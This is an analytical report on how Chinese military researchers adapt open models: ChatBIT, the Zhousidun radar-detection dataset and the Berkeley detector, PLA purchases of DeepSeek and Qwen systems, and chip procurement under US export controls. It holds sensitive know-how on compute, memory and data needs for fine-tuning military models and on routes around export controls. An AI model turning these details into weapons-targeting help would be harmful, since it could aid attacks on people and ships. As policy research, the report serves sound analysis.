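Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most language models, and questioned what the team had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the model down, but her objection still deserves an answer.

Vicuna was fine-tuned from the same base model as ChatBIT on fewer examples, and GPT-4 gave it a score of 694, against 513 for the unmodified LLaMA-13B. Small datasets can clearly turn a program that merely continues text into one that answers questions helpfully, but they are much worse at adding knowledge. At 500 tokens each, the ChatBIT team's records come to 50 million tokens, one for every 20,000 that Meta used in pretraining. They might teach the model the vocabulary of Chinese military writing and some facts about well-known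 weapons and organisations, but they could not turn a weak model into a good judge of strategy. Pineau's doubt therefore applies most strongly to the uses that the team hoped to explore later.

A Meta spokesperson made a different argument, that the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. The first Llama was old by then, but it was not the only version in use. The same Reuters report mentions work with Llama 2 at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, and Cheung found more cases. The age of the base model also matters less than Meta suggested, because a team that can fine-tune one Llama model can do the same with the next.

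Meta could have made a stronger case by pointing out how small LLaMA-13B was. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 40 times as much computation as pretraining LLaMA-13B. A hundred H100s could pretrain a model of LLaMA-13B's size in about three weeks, which was within reach of Chinese companies despite the controls. The Chinese start-up Baichuan published a 13-billion-weight model in July 2023, almost a year before the ChatBIT paper. Llama spared Zhang and colleagues the expense of pretraining, which a small research group probably could not have afforded, but it did not give China as a whole an ability that the controls had put out of reach. The conclusion would be different for an open model on the scale of V3, or for one close to the frontier.

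### The licence

Meta forbids using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", for developing weapons and for activities subject to U.S. defence export controls. Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The first Llama, which the ChatBIT team used, had a narrower licence that allowed only research and non-commercial use. Meta gave its weights only to researchers who applied for them, but they leaked online within about a week.

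None of these terms had any visible effect. Cheung called them "paper tigers", and Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta has limited ways of enforcing them on a public model. Meta cannot switch off a downloaded copy and may not know that it exists. Outsiders know about ChatBIT because its makers described it in a journal that anyone can look up, and Meta might never have noticed a team that published nothing.

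### From a cheap model to a military tool

A few months before the Reuters report, Alan Hickey of OpenAI argued in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that general-purpose models make it hard for one country to tell whether another is building AI for civilian or military use. This is largely because a state can use fine-tuning to convert a civilian model to military purposes at low cost. In one of Hickey's examples, a model learns to recognise objects in general during pretraining and is then fine-tuned on satellite and sensor data to spot an adversary's missile movements.

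Hickey called the regulation of computing power "a coarse tool" because it often holds back civilian and military work alike. ChatBIT took too little computing power for such rules to affect it. Hickey's proposals therefore rely more on openness between governments, such as sharing test results. He also noted that fine-tuning data reveals more about a developer's intentions than pretraining data does. ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogues, for example, show the model's purpose far more plainly than anything in LLaMA-13B itself.

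But Hickey counts training as only one of the costs of converting a model to military use, along with researching the application, testing the model, fitting it to military hardware and making it work with existing defence systems. There is no public evidence that anyone did this further work for ChatBIT. Zhang and colleagues did not say whether the model had entered service, and neither the Chinese defence ministry nor the researchers' institutions replied to Reuters. ChatBIT is good evidence that a military laboratory can adapt an open model almost for free, but weak evidence that the PLA has a useful new tool.

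### Similar projects

ChatBIT was unusual mainly in the attention it received. Zoe Haver, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, examined Chinese military articles, patent applications and purchasing records for *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in military intelligence. Haver (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defence industry are probably giving priority to specialised models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks, and have probably realised that general-purpose models fall short. She found it very likely that they had built intelligence tools on both Chinese and foreign models, including models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, an international research project that published the open model BLOOM.

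Haver and Cheung between them describe a range of work from the second half of 2024:

| Organisation | Models named | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVIC | Llama 2 | choosing settings for jamming enemy radar in air combat | Cheung |
| An institute under the arms maker NORINCO | Llama 2 70B | controlling simulated forces in exercises | Cheung |
| National University of Defense Technology | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | processing satellite images | Haver |
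| Ordnance Science and Research Academy, also under NORINCO | ChatGLM (Chinese) | every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation | Haver |
| Military Science Information Research Center | Llama, BLOOM and three Chinese models | writing Chinese news briefs from English-language websites | Haver |

The AVIC project's test was more convincing than ChatBIT's because it measured the job the researchers wanted done. They used Llama 2 to set the overall jamming strategy and smaller programs, trained by reinforcement learning, to react from moment to moment. In a simulated dogfight, which is very different from a real one, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25% to 31%, according to Cheung.

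The Ordnance Academy's patent, which China granted in May 2025, is the most ambitious of the five. It describes fine-tuning a model on intercepted signals, satellite imagery, technical data on weapons and reports from human sources, as well as public material. Military specialists would check and supplement the training examples, and a method related to LoRA would limit the computing power needed. If the system works, its advantage over ChatBIT will come largely from its training data. The ChatBIT team used records from the internet, much of which foreign developers can also collect, but only a government's own agencies hold its secret intelligence.

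A patent application or research paper describes what its authors want to build, which may be well ahead of anything in use. Haver did not check the technical claims and warned that developers and sellers probably exaggerate how well their tools work. She found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in purchasing records, but identified only three as probable attempts to acquire it for intelligence work. In February 2024, PLA researchers at the centre that employs Geng warned that the weaknesses of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control. Haver concluded that it was unclear how far the PLA would adopt the technology and how effective it would be.

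### ChatBIT's successors in 2025 and 2026

ChatBIT appears not to have progressed beyond the paper. In her June 2025 report, Haver discussed it among academic studies, separately from the products that companies were selling to the PLA, and there has been no public sign since then that it entered service.

Geng, one of ChatBIT's makers, moved on to a narrower task. In December 2024 the Military Science Information Research Center filed the patent application for news briefs, listing Geng as the first inventor. The proposed model would read English-language websites and write short reports in Chinese. The ChatBIT paper had described invented facts as a problem, but Geng and the co-inventors now argued that general models lack the depth of understanding and judgement that military open-source intelligence requires. Writing briefs is a more realistic job for a small model than ChatBIT's, because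 the model can take facts from the articles instead of remembering them from training. The possible base models now also included Chinese ones, which military buyers increasingly chose in 2025.

Other researchers have taken a similar approach. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* describes a small general model fine-tuned to pick out specified items from text, such as the names of people, places or organisations. Its developers also let it look up expert knowledge while working, and reported that they had built an effective specialist system at little cost. The system's output is much easier to score than a chatbot's answers about strategy.

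In August 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which the Jamestown Foundation helped compile. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), researchers with military links were widely building small, specialised models to run on their own machines. Many of these projects used answers from stronger OpenAI and Anthropic models as training examples and no longer relied on an American base model. The ChatBIT team had instead collected its training dialogues from the internet.

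## The Zhousidun dataset: detecting radars on U.S. destroyers with a small model

ChatBIT got its command of language from pretraining that its makers probably could not have afforded, but a program that spots radars on warships needs no language ability. Spotting radars is a narrow task, the first of the three levels of military capability, where very small models can be enough. An American team built a detector from Zhousidun, a Chinese collection of warship pictures, and the result gives a good idea of what it takes to build such a program and what limits it.

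### The dataset

In August 2023 researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab came across the Zhousidun dataset on Roboflow, a website where people share labelled images and train models on them. Zhousidun means "Zeus's Shield" and is the usual Chinese term for Aegis, the U.S. Navy's system for tracking and shooting down aircraft and missiles. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, describe 608 pictures, most of them showing Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, which make up nearly all of the U.S. Navy's destroyer fleet. They identified 48 of these ships by their hull numbers, along with ten Japanese and South Korean vessels and a few others.

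The boxes in Zhousidun mark parts of each ship, namely the SPY radar panels on the superstructure and the vertical launchers that hold the missiles. Ship-detection datasets usually have one box around each whole ship. Gupta and colleagues suggest that, with these labels, a small drone or a precision weapon could aim at the radar itself, which might be less escalatory than attacking the whole ship. They also suggest that the labels could help a program tell destroyers from other vessels, which models that detect whole ships often confuse.

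All the pictures seem to come from the open internet. Some carry news outlets' watermarks, the satellite views are screenshots from Google Earth, and one is a photograph of the destroyer *Paul Hamilton* that the U.S. Navy released. The name of the account that posted them suggests a link to ShanghaiTech University. Gupta and colleagues suspect that somebody published the set by accident, but they could not establish who made it or why. They thought the maker could have been a university researcher, a navy computer scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress defence employers. There is firmer evidence of military interest in the field as a whole, since several of the 76 papers the team reviewed on ship detection and related work came from the PLA's universities.

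### The Berkeley detector

Gupta and colleagues trained a model on Zhousidun to see how good a detector the pictures could produce. They chose YOLOv8-large, from a family of models that detect all the objects in a picture in a single pass and can run on a small drone. Newer designs beat the YOLO models by at least 17% on almost all the standard tests, but they are harder to train and less suited to a drone's limited processor. The team argued that YOLOv8 was a fair stand-in for whatever the PLA would use, because researchers publish the best detection methods almost at once and no government is likely to have better ones.

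They trained on 557 of the pictures and kept the other 51 for testing. For a harder test, they built a 3D scene of an Arleigh Burke destroyer in a moderate sea. They took simulated pictures of it from all around, as a small drone or satellite might see it, and used these only for testing.

The score they report, mean average precision, combines two things. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. A box counts as right if it overlaps the true box by at least half, which specialists measure as:

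overlap = area that both boxes cover ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

If a predicted box is 30 pixels to the side of the true box, and both are 100 by 100 pixels, they share 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000. The overlap is 0.54, so the prediction counts as correct. At 40 pixels, the overlap falls to 0.43 and the prediction counts as wrong.

The model also gives each box a confidence score, and average precision is calculated from the boxes ranked by that score. Suppose the pictures contain four radars and the model draws four boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. It finds the first two radars at a precision of 1 and the third at a precision of 3/4, since one of its four boxes is wrong. It misses the fourth radar, which counts as 0, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision is the average of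 this figure over the types of object, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Test pictures | Mean average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhousidun's own 51 test pictures | 0.926 | – | – |
| Simulated destroyer, all angles | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Simulated destroyer, seen from the side and above | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Simulated destroyer, seen from almost overhead | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

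The first score is excellent but probably overstates the model's performance. The dataset has about ten pictures for each ship that the team could identify, so the same ships very likely appear in both the training and the test pictures. Gupta and colleagues also report the best result from the training run, so they may have used the test pictures to choose which version of the model to report.

The detector missed about three in four components on the simulated ship, though most of the boxes it drew were right. From almost overhead, as a satellite would see the ship, it missed more than four in five. Gupta and colleagues concluded that no military was likely to field such a model. That may be slightly too harsh for a drone that films continuously. If the detector had an independent 31% chance of finding a radar in each frame, it would find the radar at least once in ten frames 98% of the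 time. But frames from one approach look alike, so a model that misses the radar once will tend to miss it again. Some of the drop in the scores may also come from differences between simulated pictures and photographs.

Gupta and colleagues were more impressed by how well the model did after training on 557 ordinary pictures. They thought that a small number of real images from drones, with modern pretraining and fine-tuning, could turn it into "a powerful detector". They did not test this prediction, but it is plausible.

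### Where the training started

This was fine-tuning only if the team started from pretrained weights. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues report 200 passes through the data, ten Nvidia P100 chips and batches of 200 pictures, but they do not say whether the model began with pretrained or random weights.

The model probably began with pretrained weights. The software came from Ultralytics, which lets users start from pretrained or random weights but recommends pretrained ones in its current training guide. Its standard weights come from training on COCO, a public set of everyday photographs. With 557 pictures in batches of 200, the program adjusts the weights three times per pass, or about 600 times in all. A score of 0.926 after so little training would be surprising for a model that started from random weights.

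The amount of computing was tiny either way. A detector applies the same weights at many places in a picture, so the rule of thumb for language models does not fit. Ultralytics lists YOLOv8-large at 43.7 million weights and 165 billion operations per picture, and training takes about three times as many operations as running the model:

3 × 165 billion × 557 pictures × 200 passes ≈ 5.5 × 10^16 operations

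That is about one two-hundredth of the estimate for ChatBIT. An H100 could do it in a few minutes. The P100 dates from 2016, six years before the first controls, and is far too slow to fall under them. Ten P100s could still finish in well under an hour if the pictures loaded quickly enough.

Pretraining the detector also takes little compute. COCO has about 118,000 training pictures, and 500 passes through them would take about 3 × 10^19 operations, or roughly a day on one H100 and less than a week on the ten P100s. A Chinese laboratory could therefore do both pretraining and fine-tuning on old hardware, without anyone else's weights, so this detector is not a case of fine-tuning getting round the controls.

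Pretrained weights help with the shortage of pictures. A model that has already learned to recognize edges, shapes and textures from everyday photographs can learn what a SPY radar looks like from hundreds of examples instead of many thousands.

### Data as the bottleneck

Pictures of ships are plentiful. *Visible Figure Part of Multi-source Maritime Ship Dataset* describes a Chinese collection of 265,233 images taken from a ship over nearly two months. It covers general categories such as cargo ships, fishing boats and buoys, so it is little use for finding the radar on an American destroyer. The hard part is collecting pictures of the right ships, from the right angles, with the sensors a weapon would carry.

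The Chinese military is working on this. The Star's *China opens world's largest ship data set* (2026) reports that a team led from the PLA's Naval Aeronautical University released more than 2,000 pairs of pictures, each pair showing the same scene in visible light and infrared. The team photographed ships off the port of Yantai from the shore and the air, at noon, dusk and night, in clear weather, rain and fog. It presented the work as a contribution to civilian research and did not mention military uses.

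Its results suggest that real conditions are much harder than pictures from the web. *Maritime Multimodal Data Resource System* (2026), which introduced the set, reports that a YOLOv8 model scored only about 0.65 on it, well short of the 0.926 that the Berkeley team achieved by the same measure. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the Chinese model had to find whole ships rather than radars. But the Chinese team had nearly four times as many pictures and tested on the same kind of picture that it trained on. A second method, designed to combine the two kinds of picture, did no better.

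Researchers can also simulate missing data. Liu, Chen and colleagues found too little public data for tracking ships with several sensors at once, so they generated some with software (*Dataset for Ship Target Tracking and Track Fusion in Sea Surveillance*, 2024). They work at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and named long-range precision strike among the applications.

The PLA probably won't face this data shortage for long. Chinese warships meet American destroyers regularly, and one came within 150 yards of a destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, so the navy may already have many close-range pictures that outsiders haven't seen. Gupta and colleagues noted that photographing allied destroyers with small drones is not trivial, but a military that regularly shadows these ships has better opportunities than a student who collects pictures from news sites.

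### The argument against compute thresholds

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie use Zhousidun as one of two examples of weapons-related AI that needs little computing power. The other is Ukraine's small models, which run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer for robots and drones. Gupta and Reddie argue that an adversary can make up for scarce computing with specialised data and efficient methods. They judge AI in war by whether it lowers the cost of destroying an enemy's most valuable equipment. By that standard, a small model that helps a cheap drone hit a destroyer may matter more than a far larger chatbot.

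The Ukrainian example is the stronger of the two because its models are in use. Gupta and Reddie write that Zhousidun's makers created it to train a model for targeting warships, though two years earlier Gupta, Reddie and their co-authors had said that nobody could be sure of its purpose. The only detector known to have been trained on it is the Berkeley team's, which was too weak to use.

Gupta and Walker made a more general case later in 2024, with a partly different team, in *Data-Centric AI Governance*. They compared two models on RefCOCO, a test in which a model reads a description of an object and marks the pixels that belong to it. PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion weights, scored 73.4 out of 100. UniLSeg, from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, has 170 million weights and scored 81.7. The result is relevant to weapons because marking an object's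 outline is close to what a targeting system has to do. But PaliGemma can also answer questions about pictures and write captions, and a specialized model's higher score on one task does not show that size is unimportant for general ability. Gupta, Walker and the others acknowledge that extra weights help when a model has enough data to use them.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that governments have concentrated on the risk that a large model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and have neglected the harm that AI already does in war through surveillance and targeting. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, AI systems that Israel used in Gaza, neither of which was a large general-purpose model. At the time, a U.S. executive order (since revoked) required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.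 They noted that almost no model had reached that threshold, and that such rules do not apply to narrowly tailored military models, which can be better at their task.

They even say that policymakers "falsely correlate" computing power with what models can do. That claim is too strong for general-purpose models. DeepSeek-V3 used about 40 times the training compute of LLaMA-13B and is far more capable, though better methods explain part of the difference.

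Some of this criticism is aimed at legal compute thresholds, which determine the models a developer must report or test, whereas chip controls limit how much computing power a country can buy. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds only for general-purpose models, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) sums up its case as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer inspection. Such a filter can work as intended even if it misses a ship detector. The criticism applies to chip controls only to the extent that the U.S. government meant them to stop systems like the detector, and the 2022 rule did list radar, jamming and other narrow military uses.

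Gupta and Reddie "do not claim that compute is irrelevant". They would replace fixed thresholds with regular tests of what a system can do with given data and hardware, and adjust export controls to match the results. That could work for cyberattacks or chemical weapons design, but not for a ship detector. The tests would show that ten chips from 2016 are enough to train one, and no government could control hardware that old and widespread.

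### Small models in weapons in 2026

Recent experience supports the view that narrow systems matter most in today's fighting. An August study by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the U.S. military's AI consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. It found that these applications greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success, and that drones, though improving, still needed a good deal of help from their pilots. Some of these applications may run on large models, but the country with the most advanced chips has not yet used those chips to change how it fights.

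Detecting a ship is also only one step in attacking it. According to The Star, Iran claimed in February 2026 to have struck the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, but Washington said the missiles or drones had not come close. The attacker first has to find the ship in a large stretch of ocean, then follow it as it moves and guide a weapon to it while the crew jams and shoots back. A better detector helps with the last step. Bresnick says Chinese strategists see the wider task of combining battlefield information as central to future wars, and advanced chips would help with that.

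### What defenders of the controls claim

Most defenders of the controls do not claim that chip limits can stop a small detector. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that supports the controls (FDD, 2025), writes that the United States designed them to slow and shrink China's progress at the frontier, not to end it. It also says the controls aim to keep U.S. AI out of the PLA's hands. Chip controls cannot do that for a detector that anyone can download.

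The most careful defence of the controls concerns larger models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick (2026) answer critics who say that the controls will not affect China's military plans. They argue that commercial laboratories build China's most capable models and the PLA then adopts them, so slowing the laboratories also slows the PLA. Zhousidun does not contradict this, because a ship detector does not depend on those laboratories.

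Jennifer Kavanagh, the director of military analysis at the research institute Defense Priorities, said one round of new controls would not stop technologies due by 2027, the year by which U.S. intelligence agencies believe the PLA has orders to be ready for an operation against Taiwan. She thought the controls were probably aimed at capabilities that would be ready in 2035. If she is right, small detectors were never the main target, because they are already available.

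Tighter controls would not change this. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. That gap could decide who trains the largest models. But even a thousandth of China's total would be several hundred times as many chips as the Berkeley team used.

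### Controls on data

If data is the scarce input, governments could try to control it. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), which summarises research reports, a RAND study of February 2026 recommended that U.S. export controls on AI and drones shift their focus from widely available hardware to specialised military training data. Khlaaf and colleagues had suggested something similar for data that supports surveillance and targeting. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, concludes that export controls may delay the spread of AI without containing it permanently, and that the long-run task is to control whatever turns models into harms.

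Such a rule could keep an American company from selling the PLA labelled drone footage. It would have done little about Zhousidun, which draws on Google Earth, news photographs and at least one picture released by the U.S. Navy. It also couldn't restrict the images the PLA takes from its own ships and aircraft, which the detector needs most.

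## Chinese military purchases of DeepSeek and Qwen systems, and of chips to run them

ChatBIT's makers fine-tuned their own military model, but many PLA units prefer to buy finished systems. Since late 2024 they have asked suppliers for systems that use commercial Chinese language models, most often DeepSeek's and sometimes Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The PLA publishes many of these requests to attract bids, and some name the model and chip it wants. The published requests are the best public evidence of what the PLA hopes to do with open models and how much computing power it thinks it needs.

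### What the PLA has asked for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They searched a larger collection of purchasing documents for keywords and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify the ones about AI, translate them and extract the main details. They then read many of the requests themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese. Their definition of AI included drones, virtual-reality equipment and data storage, so only some of the requests involve language models.

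Most of the requests had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues concluded that the PLA was trying out many cheap prototypes without expecting much of any single one. It was particularly interested in finding submarines and tracking satellites, two areas where the U.S. military is strong. It was also particularly interested in software that helps commanders make decisions, partly because Chinese leaders doubt their own officers' judgement. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

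In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick added documents from 2025 and 2026 and looked for requests that named a model or a chip. The Republican chairmen of two House committees gave further examples in a November report, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date of request | Purpose | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | running a model on a military office network and adapting it for local use | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
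| March 2025 | a cyber range (a network for practising attacks and defence) for a unit in Anhui province | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and comparison of images | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | servers for a command system | DeepSeek and Qwen | IANS |
| not given | command of a group of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
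| not given | propaganda and "psychological attack" | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |

Open models could already translate and draft documents well in 2025, so a supplier would mostly have to install one on a closed military network and connect it to the unit's files. Flight paths and image comparison are harder, so the supplier would probably also have to link the language model to other programs. In every case, someone else has already paid for pretraining, and the PLA pays for a comparatively small amount of adaptation.

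### From requests to working systems

A request shows what a unit wanted, but the unit may never have received it. Probasco and colleagues say they could not tell which proposals led to workable systems. They left out classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones. They also did not cite individual requests, because the documents are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their examples. According to IANS, the House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

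There is some evidence that purchases reached the contract stage. A September 2025 CSET study looked at contracts won by 338 suppliers. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers reported no state ownership, and together these firms won 764 AI-related contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of purchasing documents from the previous six months in which the PLA explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number, since the PLA's purchasing website posts around 25,000 notices a day. In its own search that month, Reuters found a dozen requests that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. It could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products.

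Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is, and some of their claims collected by the Jamestown Foundation are doubtful. One paper argues that DeepSeek's model is small enough to run on platforms such as drones. That cannot be true of V3 or R1, which take up 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, but it may be true of the smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. Researchers at the army's artillery and air defence academy wrote that R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms and recommended the "more compact" V3, but the two models are the same size. They also warned that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

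Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. At that rate the planners would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, so we can learn little from the comparison about the quality of either assessment. Reuters could not verify the result.

### The request for sixteen H100s

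The request most relevant to fine-tuning came in May 2025, when, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the controls restrict. It wanted them for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably means how objects such as aircraft appear to radar and heat sensors. It planned to use two language models, "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.

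McFaul and Bresnick do not say which model "DeepSeek-70B" is, but it is almost certainly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, on R1's worked solutions. V3 and R1 are far larger. An older DeepSeek model has 67 billion weights, but a laboratory would have had little reason to choose it in 2025. If this is right, the laboratory wanted to use a model that an American company had pretrained and a Chinese company had fine-tuned. U.S. export controls covered only the chips in the laboratory's plan.

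Sixteen H100s are enough to fine-tune every weight of the larger model. At 12 bytes per weight, the memory needed is:

70 billion × 12 bytes = 840 gigabytes

Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have 1,280, which leaves 440 for the intermediate results of the calculation. Manufacturers usually put eight H100s in a server. One server's 640 gigabytes is too little, so two servers are the smallest standard purchase that could run the model this way. That may be why the laboratory asked for sixteen.

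McFaul and Bresnick do not say whether the laboratory meant to fine-tune the models or only run them. Running both at 16 bits per weight takes about 204 gigabytes of memory, or three H100s, so sixteen would be more than enough for a small research group to run them. The laboratory could also have used the chips to train other models on radar and infrared data.

The computation is modest. Suppose the laboratory fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight model on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and went through them three times:

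6 × 70 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 operations

Sixteen H100s would need four to seven hours at 30% to 50% of their top speed. Meta pretrained the Llama 3 model of this size on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take the same sixteen chips 25 to 40 years.

The laboratory could also have used fewer or weaker chips. With LoRA, the frozen weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with a little room to spare. With QLoRA, they take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese chip that was already on the market, has 64 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them could hold the full fine-tuning job, though they would be slower. David Feith, a former U.S. official, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as China's best, according to testimony on the Hudson Institute's website. Even at an eighth of the speed,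 the job would take only one and a half to two and a half days.

There is no public evidence that the laboratory received its H100s. If it did, a military research budget could probably have covered the price. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted U.S. chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. At that price, sixteen chips would cost about half a million dollars.

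Other military-linked buyers want similar amounts. In 2026 Bloomberg found that at least seven Chinese universities with military ties were trying to buy or rent H200s, often a single server with eight. Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said one such server was enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. Calculations support his claim for a model with 70 billion weights. For the largest open models, which have a trillion weights or more, eight H200s would be enough only with memory-saving methods such as QLoRA.

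### How many chips the PLA needs to run its models

Running a model after a laboratory has adapted it takes chips, so a shortage could hold the PLA back at this stage too. The computing power needed depends on the number of users and the length of the answers.

DeepSeek has published figures that allow a rough estimate of the chips needed. Over one day at the end of February 2025, it used an average of about 1,800 H800s to serve V3 and R1 to all users of its website, app and paid service. These chips generated 168 billion tokens, or about 93 million each. The table applies that rate to hypothetical military uses, assuming 20 requests per officer per day in each.

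| Use | Tokens written per day | H800s needed |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, answers of 1,000 tokens | 20,000 | less than a thousandth of one |
| 100,000 officers, answers of 1,000 tokens | 2 billion | about 22 |
| 100,000 officers, answers of 10,000 tokens, with long reasoning | 20 billion | about 220 |
| 100,000 AI agents, each writing 20 tokens a second all day | 173 billion | about 1,900 |

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps without waiting for a person, so it can generate far more text than anyone has time to read. Running 100,000 agents around the clock would take about as many chips as DeepSeek's entire service used in early 2025.

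The PLA would need more chips than the table suggests, because it could not use them as efficiently as DeepSeek, which keeps its chips busy by combining the requests of millions of users. According to McFaul and Bresnick, most of the PLA's procurement requests are for equipment on the buyer's own premises. A unit of 200 officers running a compressed copy of V3 on its own eight-chip server would use about half of one percent of the server's capacity. A thousand such units would need 8,000 chips to do the work of about 43 in a shared data centre. The PLA could connect units to a common military cloud, but it would then depend on communications that an enemy might cut.

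Commercial demand is growing much faster. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's next-generation chips in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026), and the timing depends on how many Huawei can make. The planned order is almost 90 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to serve its customers in early 2025, though some of the new chips may be for training.

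The PLA's likely needs for office work and intelligence summaries are small compared with such plans. Even 8,000 chips are less than 0.2% of the 4.6 million that the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated China would have by the end of 2025. A national shortage would seriously hurt companies that compete for chips, but the armed forces could probably claim the few thousand they need. The shortage would matter more if the PLA wanted to run millions of agents, or models that continuously process data from satellites, ships and drones.

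Chips that are poor for training models can also be good for running them. McFaul and Bresnick report that in July 2025 a PLA buyer asked for a server with Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The H20 calculates at about a seventh of the H100's speed, but its memory is slightly larger and faster. Generating answers depends more on fast memory than on fast calculation, so the H20 can match or beat the H100 at it.

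### U.S. chips and Huawei chips

The PLA has kept requesting Nvidia chips despite the controls. The business-intelligence company WireScreen reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records. Costello (2026) reported in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* that buyers increasingly used middlemen, shell companies and rented computing. The Wire China, a news magazine on Chinese business, counted 540 requests by PLA units or academies for specific chip models in WireScreen's data from 2019 to 2025. Almost half were for the A100 or the A800, a version that Nvidia made for China. The count covers some years before October 2022, during which Nvidia could still legally sell the A100 to many Chinese buyers.

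The records behind the WireScreen report include suppliers' agreements to deliver chips but not the deliveries themselves, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). John Costello, who wrote the report, went further than this evidence when he told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that U.S. technology was equipping the Chinese military. A later investigation by The Wire China (2026) found that at least 23 of the companies Nvidia lists as partners in China had won contracts from military-linked buyers since 2022, but its records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

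Patents are better evidence of use, because researchers describe the equipment they worked with. Reuters found 35 patent applications over two years in which researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven defence-linked universities mentioned using A100s. Fifteen applications from the same institutions mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force's engineering university applied for a patent on a system, trained on A100s, that detects targets in satellite or aerial images. The A100s may have entered China before the controls, but Reuters could not determine when.

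Yet the PLA also wants Chinese hardware. McFaul and Bresnick write that many of the requests they read required domestic technology. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the private company Shanxi 100 Trust has won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. Its computers run mainly on Huawei processors and AI chips, and it advertises their Chinese origin. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation told Reuters that the PLA had used such contractors more in 2025, though Reuters could not independently confirm this.

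Costello found that suppliers frequently hid American chips inside servers they described as Chinese. The number of PLA requests that require domestic technology therefore probably overstates how far the PLA has switched to Huawei, but nobody outside China knows by how much.

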